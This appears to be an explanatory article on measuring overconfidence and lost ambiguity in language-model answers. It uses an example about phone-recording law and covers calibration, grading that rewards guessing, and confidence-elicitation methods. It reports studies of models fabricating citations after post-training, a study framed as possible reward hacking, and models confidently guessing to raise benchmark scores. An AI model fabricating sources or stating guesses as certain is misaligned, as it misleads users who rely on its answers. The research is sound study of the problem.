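# Overconfidence and lost ambiguity in language-model answers: how to measure them and what reformatting does

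## What an overconfident answer is, and what it means to flatten ambiguity

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that write text by predicting how it is likely to continue. People now ask these assistants questions they once took to a search engine, a handbook or a lawyer. An answer with defensible content can still express more certainty than the model's record of right answers supports. It can also lack conditions and alternative readings, either because the model never produced them or because they were lost when a person or a program shortened the answer or put it into headings, bullets or fields. Excess certainty and missing qualifications need different tests, although they often occur together and are easy to mistake for one problem.

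### An example: recording a phone call

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant, "Is it legal to record a phone call?" and gets the answer, "Yes, if one party consents." The law is more complicated than that answer.

The answer is a fair statement of American federal law. The federal wiretapping statute, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (U.S. Code, 2023), allows a private person to record a call if they are taking part in it or if a participant has agreed beforehand. It does not allow this if the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue).

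States may set stricter rules. The Reporters Committee's *Introduction to the Reporter's Recording Guide*, a legal guide for journalists, lists about eleven states that mainly require the consent of everyone in the conversation, including Florida, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington. Connecticut and Nevada let one participant record a face-to-face conversation but require everyone's consent for a phone call. Missouri and Oregon do the reverse. In California, the Penal Code's *Section 632* (2024) makes it a crime to record a "confidential communication" without the consent of all parties, and *Section 632.7* (2023) requires the same consent for calls that involve a mobile or cordless phone.

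Germany is stricter still. Section 201 of its Criminal Code, reprinted in the Bavarian Interior Ministry's *Vorschriften aus dem Strafgesetzbuch (StGB), über die zu belehren ist* (2024), makes it a crime to record another person's non-public speech without authorisation, with a penalty of up to three years in prison or a fine. *Recording phone or video calls without all-party consent is a criminal offence*, a note by the law firm Cross Channel Lawyers, applies that section to phone calls recorded without the other party's permission.

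The answer is right for two people talking within Virginia, wrong for two people in Nevada, and could lead someone in Munich to commit a criminal offence. The question doesn't indicate where the user is. It would be better to ask where both people on the call are, or at least to tell the user that the rule depends on their locations. The answer also omits the exception for criminal and tortious purposes. This fault is smaller, and it is different because the exception is part of the federal rule and can be stated without guessing where the user is.

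### Four sources of doubt

The federal rule may appear many times in a model's training text and Nevada's rule hardly at all. If a user asks about Nevada by name, the model may guess. This uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. The question has one right answer, which more training text or the statute itself would supply.

Some questions have no settled answer. If a reporter in Virginia records a call with someone in Maryland, which requires everyone's consent, it is unclear which state's law applies. According to the Reporters Committee, some courts have applied the law of the place where the recording device is, and others the law of the place where the person being recorded is. A model that recalled every judgment perfectly would still be right to be uncertain, because the judgments conflict. Only a new development, such as a higher court's ruling, can end this kind of uncertainty.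 The law firm note *California Supreme Court Increases Privacy Protections for Covered Cellular Communications*, from Akin Gump, describes an April 2021 ruling in which California's highest court overturned the state's court of appeal and held that section 632.7 binds the participants in a call as well as outside eavesdroppers. Since then, uncertainty on that point has been an ordinary gap in knowledge for any model whose training text ended before the ruling.

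The phone question as first asked also has several readings, one for each place the user might have in mind. The model could resolve this ambiguity by asking the user which place they mean, but not by knowing more law.

Greater knowledge can increase this kind of doubt. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "world ambiguity", the set of correct answers a question admits, from "model ambiguity", the part of that set a particular model can produce. For example, the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* has two answers: Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. A model that has learned about only one of the films has no alternative to offer. On AmbigQA, a dataset that includes many questions with more than one valid answer, larger and more capable models produced more of the valid answers, but even the strongest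 remained well below the average number that exist. A flat answer from a weak model may therefore result from missing knowledge, while the same answer from a strong model leaves out alternatives it could have given. Asking the model about each reading separately is a simple way to find out which is the case.

The last source of doubt is a term with unclear boundaries. California's section 632 protects a conversation carried on in circumstances that "may reasonably indicate" that a party wants it kept private, and excludes one that the parties may reasonably expect others to overhear. A landline call from a locked office clearly meets that definition, but even a lawyer who knows the statute by heart could be unsure about a call from a desk in a shared room with a colleague three metres away. A court can draw the line for one case and a legislature can draw it for all, but either would have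 to decide where it falls, because there is no fact to look up.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness, which are easy to confuse. A term is ambiguous in the strict sense if it has several discrete meanings, as "harmful" does when it may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Vague terms have one meaning with an unclear boundary. Everybody understands "tall", for example, but no particular height makes a person tall. An ambiguous term can be clarified by choosing or listing its meanings, whereas the difficulty with a vague term is deciding whether it applies to the case at hand. Many words are both ambiguous and vague. Even after a speaker has settled on emotional harm, it may be unclear whether a given remark causes any.

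More knowledge removes only the doubt that comes from missing knowledge. The research literature often divides uncertainty into two kinds instead of four: *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from what a model has not learned, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which belongs to the data or the task. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) follows the usual convention of classing ambiguous inputs as aleatoric and calling aleatoric uncertainty irreducible. "Irreducible" fits badly, since a user can reduce the ambiguity of the phone question by typing "Nevada". Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, also point out that clarification can reduce ambiguity. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split "too crude" for language models and argues for sorting uncertainty by its source.

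Each kind of uncertainty calls for a different response. If a system lacks knowledge, it should look the answer up or decline to answer. If the evidence is divided, it should report both sides. If the question is ambiguous, it should ask the user what they meant, and if a term is vague, it should explain where the clear cases end. A single confidence number doesn't show which of these responses is right. It can also be low when the model is perfectly able to answer. For example, a request to name one desert animal has many good answers, so the model will spread its probability over all of them.

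Goloburda and colleagues tested how well existing methods estimate uncertainty when missing knowledge is not its only source. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one that nobody could answer without asking for missing details. They ran 16 methods on five models and scored how well each method picked out the answers to reject, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 a random one. Every method did worse when missing knowledge was not the only source of uncertainty. Asking the model for its confidence scored 0.611 on the single-answer questions, 0.262 on those with several right answers, and 0.422 on a mixture of single-answer and underspecified questions. The phone question may well be harder to catch than these underspecified questions because it has a tempting default reading.

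### The basic terms

*Confidence* is the probability that a model assigns, states or implies that its answer is correct. Assigned confidence comes from the model's internal numbers. Stated confidence is explicit in the text, as in "I am 90% sure". Implied confidence is what a reader would infer from the wording, and a bare "Yes" implies high confidence. The three can differ widely for the same answer, so any confidence figure needs a label showing which kind it is.

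*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. The condition fits on one line:

P(correct given confidence p) = p

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be right. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, pair calibration with *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The two are independent. A model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so a user can't use its confidence to choose which answers to check.

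*Overconfidence* means that average confidence over a set of answers is higher than accuracy. If a model answers a hundred legal questions with an average confidence of 90% and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Finer measures of calibration error all start from this comparison. Strictly speaking, no single answer is overconfident. The phone answer can be called overconfident only as part of a set, such as all the flat answers a model gives to legal questions, and only if the answers in that set are less accurate on average than they sound.

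A *hedge* is a word or phrase that lowers the stated certainty of a claim, such as "may" or "probably". A *caveat* states a limit on a claim: a condition, an exception, a restriction to a certain population or a weakness in the evidence. "If one party consents" and "unless the purpose is criminal" are both caveats. Adding a hedge does not make up for a missing caveat. "Probably yes, if one party consents" is less certain than the original answer but no more useful to the person in Munich, who needs to know that the answer depends on the country.

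*Flattening* is giving one reading, or one side of divided evidence, as if there were no other. It is close to what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call "ambiguity collapse", which covers contested and open-textured words but not divided evidence. They add that models must often pick one reading to be useful, and that doing so is a fault only where it leads to harm. For example, if a user has said they live in Virginia, an answer about criminal law doesn't need to cover German law.

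A calibration test can miss flattening. Suppose the answer key for the phone question contains only the federal rule. The flattened answer then counts as correct, and high confidence in it counts as well calibrated. Scoring against that key can't reveal the fault, which is in the question and the key itself.

A *template* is a fixed layout for an answer, such as headings with bullets, a table, a "key points" box or fields in JSON (a text format that programs read). *Abstention* is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". *Faithful wording* expresses a level of certainty that matches the model's own measured confidence, whether or not that confidence is calibrated.

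### Where the probabilities come from

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and repeats the step. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, and several ways of measuring confidence rely on that variation. In a hypothetical example, after the phone question a model might give 70% to "Yes" and 20% to "It", the start of "It depends". These percentages are the probabilities of each continuation of the text, not the probability that recording is legal. If a claim can be worded in ten ways, its probability is also divided among those wordings.

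The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers first train a model on a large and varied body of data, then adapt it with methods such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning. This later stage, called *post-training*, turns a next-word predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers. People also rate or compare its answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more probable. Raters respond to manner as well as content, so post-training can change how sure a model sounds without giving it any new facts. Wang and Zhang warn that a model's stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication more than the grounds for its answer.

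### Four points at which certainty can go wrong

Certainty can be distorted at four points between the training data and the reader's mind. The phone exchange and the figures in the table are invented.

| Where | What a test compares | How the phone answer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| In the internal probabilities | Assigned confidence with accuracy | The model assigns 95% to its answers on recording law and gets 70% of them right |
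| From the probabilities to the wording | Certainty of the wording with assigned confidence | The model assigns 60% and writes a flat "Yes" |
| From the wording to a shortened or formatted version | Hedges, caveats and readings before and after | The full answer lists the stricter states; the "key points" box has only "Legal with one-party consent" |
| From that version to the reader's belief | What the text supports with what readers believe after reading it | The box includes "in most US states", and a reader in Nevada still concludes that she may record |

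The first comparison requires an answer key, the second requires a way to score wording numerically, the third requires two versions of the same text, and the last requires human participants. If a model writes directly into a template, there is no earlier version, so the tester has to generate a plain one for the third comparison.

Passing a test at one point doesn't show that a model will pass at the next. A model that assigns 95%, writes "almost certainly" and is right 70% of the time has wording that is faithful to its internal probability, but it is poorly calibrated. Another model may have well-calibrated internal probabilities but write "Yes" to everything. Models can also recognize ambiguity without acting on it. Tang and colleagues cite work by Su and Cardie in which models often identified a question as ambiguous when asked directly but just answered it in ordinary use, so they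 would have passed a test that measured only recognition.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that people often treat a model's confident prose as *the* answer, whereas they might treat a person's reply as one input to their own thinking. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiment on readers, so what readers believe still needs to be tested.

Errors at different points can also cancel. If a model's internal probabilities are too high but its wording is too cautious, readers may end up about as confident as they should be. A developer who then corrects the probabilities, but not how the model puts them into words, will make those readers too doubtful. Testing only readers would not have revealed either error before the correction, and testing only the internal probabilities would make the correction look like an improvement.

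## Why language models sound surer than they are

Excess certainty can come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word, or from the post-training that follows. It can also come from developers' tendency to keep the candidate versions of a model that score well on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. These causes produce different faults, so a tester who knows them can choose questions that expose each fault.

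### Pretraining: calibrated and still wrong

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically how pretraining leads to false statements. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI and one was at Georgia Tech. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

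Mistakes in the training text would be an obvious explanation, so the authors assume there are none. Their argument compares writing true statements with the seemingly easier job of recognizing them:

1. Take all the plausible statements on a subject and divide them into a valid set V and a false set E. "I don't know" counts as valid. The model's error rate is the total probability it assigns to the statements in E.
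2. Set up a test of recognition. Half of its statements come from the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are false statements picked at random.
3. Use the language model to take the test. If it assigns a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, count that as a verdict of "valid". Otherwise count it as "false".
4. Compare how often these verdicts are wrong (the misclassification rate) with how often the model writes something false.

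The result is a lower bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last two terms are usually small. For a birthday, V contains the right date and "I don't know", while E contains 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is about half a percentage point. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

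The factor of two comes from how the test weights its statements. A false statement that the model wrongly accepts has a weight of 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice that weight. Wrongly rejected valid statements matter for a different reason. If δ is small, the model gives about the right total probability to the statements below the threshold. The valid ones can hold only a little of that probability, at most 1/|E| each, so the rest must fall on false ones.

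A simple case shows how close the bound can be to the actual error rate. Suppose a model has learned nothing about one person's birthday, so it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates and never answers "I don't know". Every date gets a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all of them. It therefore misclassifies only the valid half of the test, a misclassification rate of 50%. With δ at zero, the bound puts its error rate at 99.45% or more, and its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.73%.

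This model is perfectly calibrated because it assigns each date a probability of 1/365, and each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. But the software prints only one date, and the answer "She was born on 3 March" is overconfident because its wording gives the reader no sign of the other 364 dates.

Pretraining tends to produce this kind of calibration because it minimizes the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that comes next. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of the statements above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss, so a well-trained model should have a small δ. This property is weaker than calibration as usually defined, because it compares totals at a single threshold rather than at every level of confidence.

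The bound allows for models that never make a false statement. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, applies it to two such models. A model that reproduces the training distribution exactly can tell valid statements from false ones, so its misclassification rate is near zero and the bound allows an error rate of zero. A model that always writes "I don't know" is a poor classifier, but its δ is close to 1 because it puts all its probability on a sentence that makes up little of the training text. Abstaining therefore avoids errors, but it makes the model's output less like the text it is learning to imitate. The abstentions in that text don't help much, because they reflect the limits of the writers' knowledge rather than the model's.

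### Facts that appear once

A model can learn the patterns of spelling and grammar from examples and apply them to new words, but it has no pattern from which to infer someone's birthday. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

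The number of facts a model saw only once in training indicates how much it has not seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If one in five of a birdwatcher's sightings is of a species she has seen only that once, the chance that her next sighting is a new species is also about one in five. The model may have memorized the facts it saw once, but if it must state a fact it has never seen, it can only guess.

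"Roughly" here allows for a correction that shrinks as the training set grows. Apart from δ and a small term for the number of possible answers, the correction is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 points for a hundred million, so the guarantee is weak for small collections of facts.

The prediction fits the capitals of countries well. Models rarely get them wrong, and most appear many times in the training text. It fits references to books and articles less well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the work published in *Nature*, that publications usually appear in several places, yet models have often invented references. They suggest that neural networks may be bad at storing such records. Models are also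 poorly suited to counting letters, because they process tokens rather than letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly counted one.

Pretraining can be expected to produce specific, fluent and false details about things the training text rarely mentions. A tester can check for this by pairing common facts with rare ones, such as the federal rule on recording calls and Nevada's rule, and asking each question several times. If errors increase with rarity and the wrong answers differ from run to run, the model is probably guessing at something it never learned. A wrong answer that stays the same needs another explanation, such as a mistake that many websites repeat.

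### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. A right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

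and its score for abstaining is 0. Answering is better whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the preprint, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

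Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, drawn mainly from popular leaderboards, and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model mark each response out of 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention still scores 0, the expected score for answering becomes

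p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, set L = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model with 0.6 confidence then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. Under binary grading the same answer would be worth +0.6.

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at confidence 0.6 | Better choice |
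|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The 2026 version has the correct figure.

The calculation assumes that confidence matches accuracy. A model that assigns 0.9 to answers that are right 60% of the time will answer when t is 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Penalties therefore expose overconfidence as well as guessing.

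Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some school examinations have used. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an "open rubric". A model can then guess when a wrong answer is harmless and hold back when it would do serious harm. Some developers already penalize errors in their benchmarks. Horokh and Rizzo mention that Anthropic used a score in 2026 that subtracts a point for each error. That sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% for every question, whether the subject is an obscure acronym or the load limit of an elevator.

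Binary grading explains why a model guesses instead of declining to answer, but not why it states the guess without hedging. "Probably Sterling Holloway" and "Sterling Holloway" earn the same point if the name is right, so a model could hedge every guess without losing points, unless the grader treats a hedge as a refusal. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis concerns the decision about what to say, and they leave the finer expression of doubt to other work.

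They also leave ambiguity out of their definition of an error. If a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones, neither the question nor the answer shows the mistake. Binary grading still rewards guessing in these cases, though. A model that responds to "Is it legal to record a phone call?" by asking where the callers are will score 0 if the answer key contains only the federal rule. Binary grading should therefore lead models to ask too few clarifying questions, as well as to abstain too rarely.

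A tester can check for overconfidence and lost ambiguity by including questions with no available answer and questions that lack a necessary detail. The tester can also repeat the questions with different stated penalties for wrong answers. If a model abstains no more often when a wrong answer loses 9 points than when it loses none, the model isn't adjusting its answers to the penalty.

### Post-training and the taste for confident answers

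The best-known evidence that post-training affects calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plotted the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint both plots and describe the pretrained model as well calibrated. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the preprint he co-wrote, Vempala says that post-training made GPT-4 hallucinate less but also made it less well calibrated.

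Those plots show the confidence that one model, since replaced by many others, assigned to the letters A to D, and don't cover the wording of longer answers. Nor is every departure from the pretrained probabilities a fault. A model that learns to write "I don't know" instead of guessing a birthday has moved away from its training text, so its δ goes up, but its confidence in the answers it still gives may match its accuracy. Abstention can't account for the change on multiple-choice questions without an "I don't know" option.

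One likely cause of confident wording is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this part of post-training, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers human raters will prefer, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident-sounding answers, the assistant will learn to sound confident.

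In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They gave the models the same answer with a high confidence score and with a low one, so correctness could not explain any preference between the two. Every reward model tended to prefer the high score, although the strength of the bias varied. They also compared the confidence that assistants stated before and after training on human feedback. On five datasets, including mathematics, science and professional knowledge, the trained models consistently stated more confidence than their accuracy justified.

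Reward models learn from human choices, so their bias probably reflects a bias in the people who made those choices. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) summarizes DeVilling's broader claim that this training rewards assertive fluency over justification. Small differences in wording strongly affect how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Reliance isn't the same as preference, since a person can appreciate a hedged answer and still check it. But raters who judge answers by how usable they seem have a reason to score hedged ones lower.

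A model sounds overconfident when its wording is more certain than the probability it assigns to its answer. A tester can compare the model's hedges with its internal probabilities. Where the developer has released both the assistant and the pretrained model it came from, the tester can also compare their answers. If both state the same facts but the assistant sounds more certain, training on human feedback is a plausible cause. Raters can also reward surface features unrelated to certainty, such as lists and bold type.

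### Right-or-wrong rewards

Many recent models, especially those that write out their reasoning before they answer, go through another kind of post-training, in which a program checks the final answer to a mathematics or coding problem and gives a reward only if it is correct. This reward doesn't depend on a rater's taste, but it makes binary grading part of training itself.

A right-or-wrong reward can push probabilities too high. Suppose that for some kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time, and the model cannot tell which case it faces. Pretraining favours assigning 60% to A and 40% to B, which matches the text. But a model that picks its answers in those proportions averages a reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, whereas a model that always answers A averages 0.6. Training with this reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards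 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which this seems to have happened. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward and tested it on a 2024 mathematics competition. Accuracy improved, but the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it was very confident even in its wrong answers. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, which made confidence less useful for choosing which answers to check. The experiment covers one model and one subject, and larger models might behave differently. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) similarly argues that rewarding correctness doesn't produce calibration, and that developers have to train for it separately, for example by adding calibration to the reward.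 It also points out that some systems use stated confidence to decide which answers to check again, so they miss confident errors.

For testers, the main consequence is that agreement between runs becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct. A pretrained model that doesn't know someone's birthday will usually give different dates when asked repeatedly, but after training with a right-or-wrong reward, it may give the same wrong date every time.

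### Is grading really to blame?

It is not disputed that guessing can raise benchmark scores, but this doesn't show that benchmarks cause the behaviour of finished models. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimize benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and training methods. That claim is about how companies work, so it needs evidence beyond a proof about scoring rules.

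They tested part of the claim on four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), using a simple method for reducing errors on SimpleQA. The model generates two answers, judges whether they agree, and abstains if they don't. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.36 for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 point per error, the method raised every model's score, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

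The method also scored better when the stated penalty was zero, but this result means less than it seems to, because abstaining makes no sense without a penalty and the model instead chose the better of its two answers. The results at penalties of 3 and 9 points are more informative. Without the method, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. This is good evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't show whether past grading caused it.

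Some figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models are "always in exam mode". Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.37 on plain SimpleQA questions and 0.46 when the prompt told it to make its best guess, so without that instruction it withheld answers that would have earned points. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Accuracy scores are evidently at most one of several pressures on a developer's decisions.

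Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes, but they did not separate the two by experiment. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to do so with 900 questions on American case law, scientific literature and medicine. Some asked for well-known sources, some for real but obscure ones, and some for sources that did not exist. A model is unlikely to recall an obscure source and can't recall one that doesn't exist, so ignorance alone should produce similar behaviour on both. Naboulsi therefore preregistered the prediction that, if incentives mattered, post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest.

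Across twelve open models at different stages of training, the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Some of these rates may be too high because the automated judge sometimes failed to confirm real sources. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models, but not in the three original pretrained ones. The increase was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted, even after he added three more models. He concludes "possibly, but not proven" on whether a reward for looking well sourced is the cause. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, and so supply citations when asked. The study covers models of up to 72 billion parameters, well below the largest in use.

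OpenAI argues that greater accuracy won't eliminate hallucination, because some questions have no available answer and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%. Kalai and colleagues say that giving models a search engine helps, but that binary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. They think adding more hallucination benchmarks would have little effect while hundreds of other benchmarks reward guessing, so they want to change the main benchmarks.

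They concede that stating penalties makes a test less realistic, because users rarely say how confident an answer needs to be. The right penalty is also hard to choose. In Horokh and Rizzo's example, a wrong birthday is usually harmless but could be serious if a hospital needs the date to confirm a patient's treatment.

No one has tested whether changing benchmarks would change how developers train models. The Qwen3-8B result supports the idea that training with a right-or-wrong reward raises a model's confidence, but public leaderboards affect training only through developers' decisions. Naboulsi argues that proving a reward causes fabrication would require changing the reward during training. To test the grading account this way, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same questions, one with right-or-wrong scoring and one with a penalty for errors, and compare how often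 each answers when it should abstain.

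## Getting a confidence value from a model and checking its wording against it

Testing a model for overconfidence requires a number for its confidence, and how a tester can get one depends mainly on their access to the model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can read the probability of every token it writes. Companies that sell access to a closed model often return only its text, so the tester has to ask the model for its confidence or infer it from repeated answers to the same question.

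### Token probabilities

The method that takes the least computation is to read the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which requires no extra calls to the model. For a multiple-choice question, the tester takes the model's raw scores for the tokens A, B, C and D where the answer should appear and rescales them to add up to 1. The chosen letter's share is the model's assigned confidence.

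The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer scores lower than a short one even if every token has the same probability. At 0.9 per token, a three-token answer gets 0.73 and a ten-token answer gets 0.35. Averaging over the tokens removes most of this penalty, but the result is no longer the probability of the answer. Neither figure includes the probability of other wordings of the same claim.

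A tester with a complete list of possible answers can avoid these problems by calculating a probability for each one. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) did this for tasks such as sorting customers' messages by topic. Labels like "very positive" and "very negative" share their first token, so the tester has to include each label's tokens at least up to the one where it differs from the others. Replacing the labels with single letters is simpler, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. A model left to answer freely may also start with a word like "Sure", and then the first token's probabilities reveal little about the answer.

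### The probability of "True"

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced another method. After the model answers a question, the tester gives it the question and answer in a second prompt and asks whether the answer is true. The tester then reads the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False" and rescales them to add up to 1. The rescaled probability of "True", usually written P(True), is the confidence value.

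P(True) takes one more short call and still requires token probabilities. It suits free text because differently worded answers, such as "Sterling Holloway" and "It was Holloway", can both be judged true. Its main weakness is that the judge has the same gaps and false information as the answering model.

### A stated percentage

If only text is available, the tester can ask the model to give a confidence percentage with its answer. This takes one call and works with any model, but the percentage may hardly vary between answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, 1,000 trivia questions. The model gave near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers and got 57.2% right. The percentages were therefore almost useless for deciding which answers to check.

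Some prompts ask the model for several candidate answers, which makes its confidence values more varied. In one version that Wang and Zhang tested, the model divides 100% among the candidates and "None of the above", so it can't give every candidate a high score.

The wording of the request also affects the confidence value. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence in equivalent ways, such as the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. The change in wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8. A system that sends every answer below 0.8 to a human would therefore handle those answers differently depending only on how the request was worded.

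### Agreement among repeated samples

A tester can also ask the model the same question several times and count how many answers match the one being tested. If seven of ten match, the model's confidence in that answer is 70%. This method works without token probabilities, but the model must run once for each sample.

Agreement among repeated answers is a poor guide to correctness when a model keeps making the same mistake. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers to each trivia question from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. All three extra answers repeated the original error for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. Post-training with right-or-wrong rewards may make such repeated errors more common.

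### Semantic entropy

Counting matches requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and then measures how widely they spread over the groups. A second, smaller model usually does the grouping by checking whether two answers imply each other.

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. Six answers name Sterling Holloway, three name Scarlett Johansson and one names somebody else. If p is the share of samples in each group, the entropy is

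H = −Σ p ln p = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with the natural logarithm. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0 nats, and ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30. A program that compared exact wording could report 2.30 even for ten answers with the same meaning, if each were phrased differently.

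Nine of these ten answers are correct for one of the two films, and 0.57 of the 0.90 nats comes from the split between Holloway and Johansson. The tester can check this by adding the film's year to the question and asking again. If the entropy drops sharply, most of it came from the question's ambiguity.

Entropy also describes the whole set of answers, so "Holloway" and the one stray name get the same value of 0.90. To compare entropy with accuracy, the tester has to convert it to a scale from 0 to 1 using questions with known answers. Wang and Zhang reserved 50 examples from each dataset for this kind of tuning.

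### How the methods compare

The table gives discrimination scores (AUROC) from four evaluations published in 2026. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A method no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Method | Cook and Song: nine open models, classification | Cacioli: Gemma 3 4B, trivia | Wang and Zhang: four models, open questions | Meyer and colleagues: DeepSeek Flash / Claude Sonnet 5, trivia |
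|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.70 | – | – |
| P(True) | 0.74 | – | – | 0.92 / 0.96 |
| Stated percentage, one run | 0.62–0.66 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.96 / 0.94 |
| Stated percentage, averaged over five runs | – | – | 0.81 | – |
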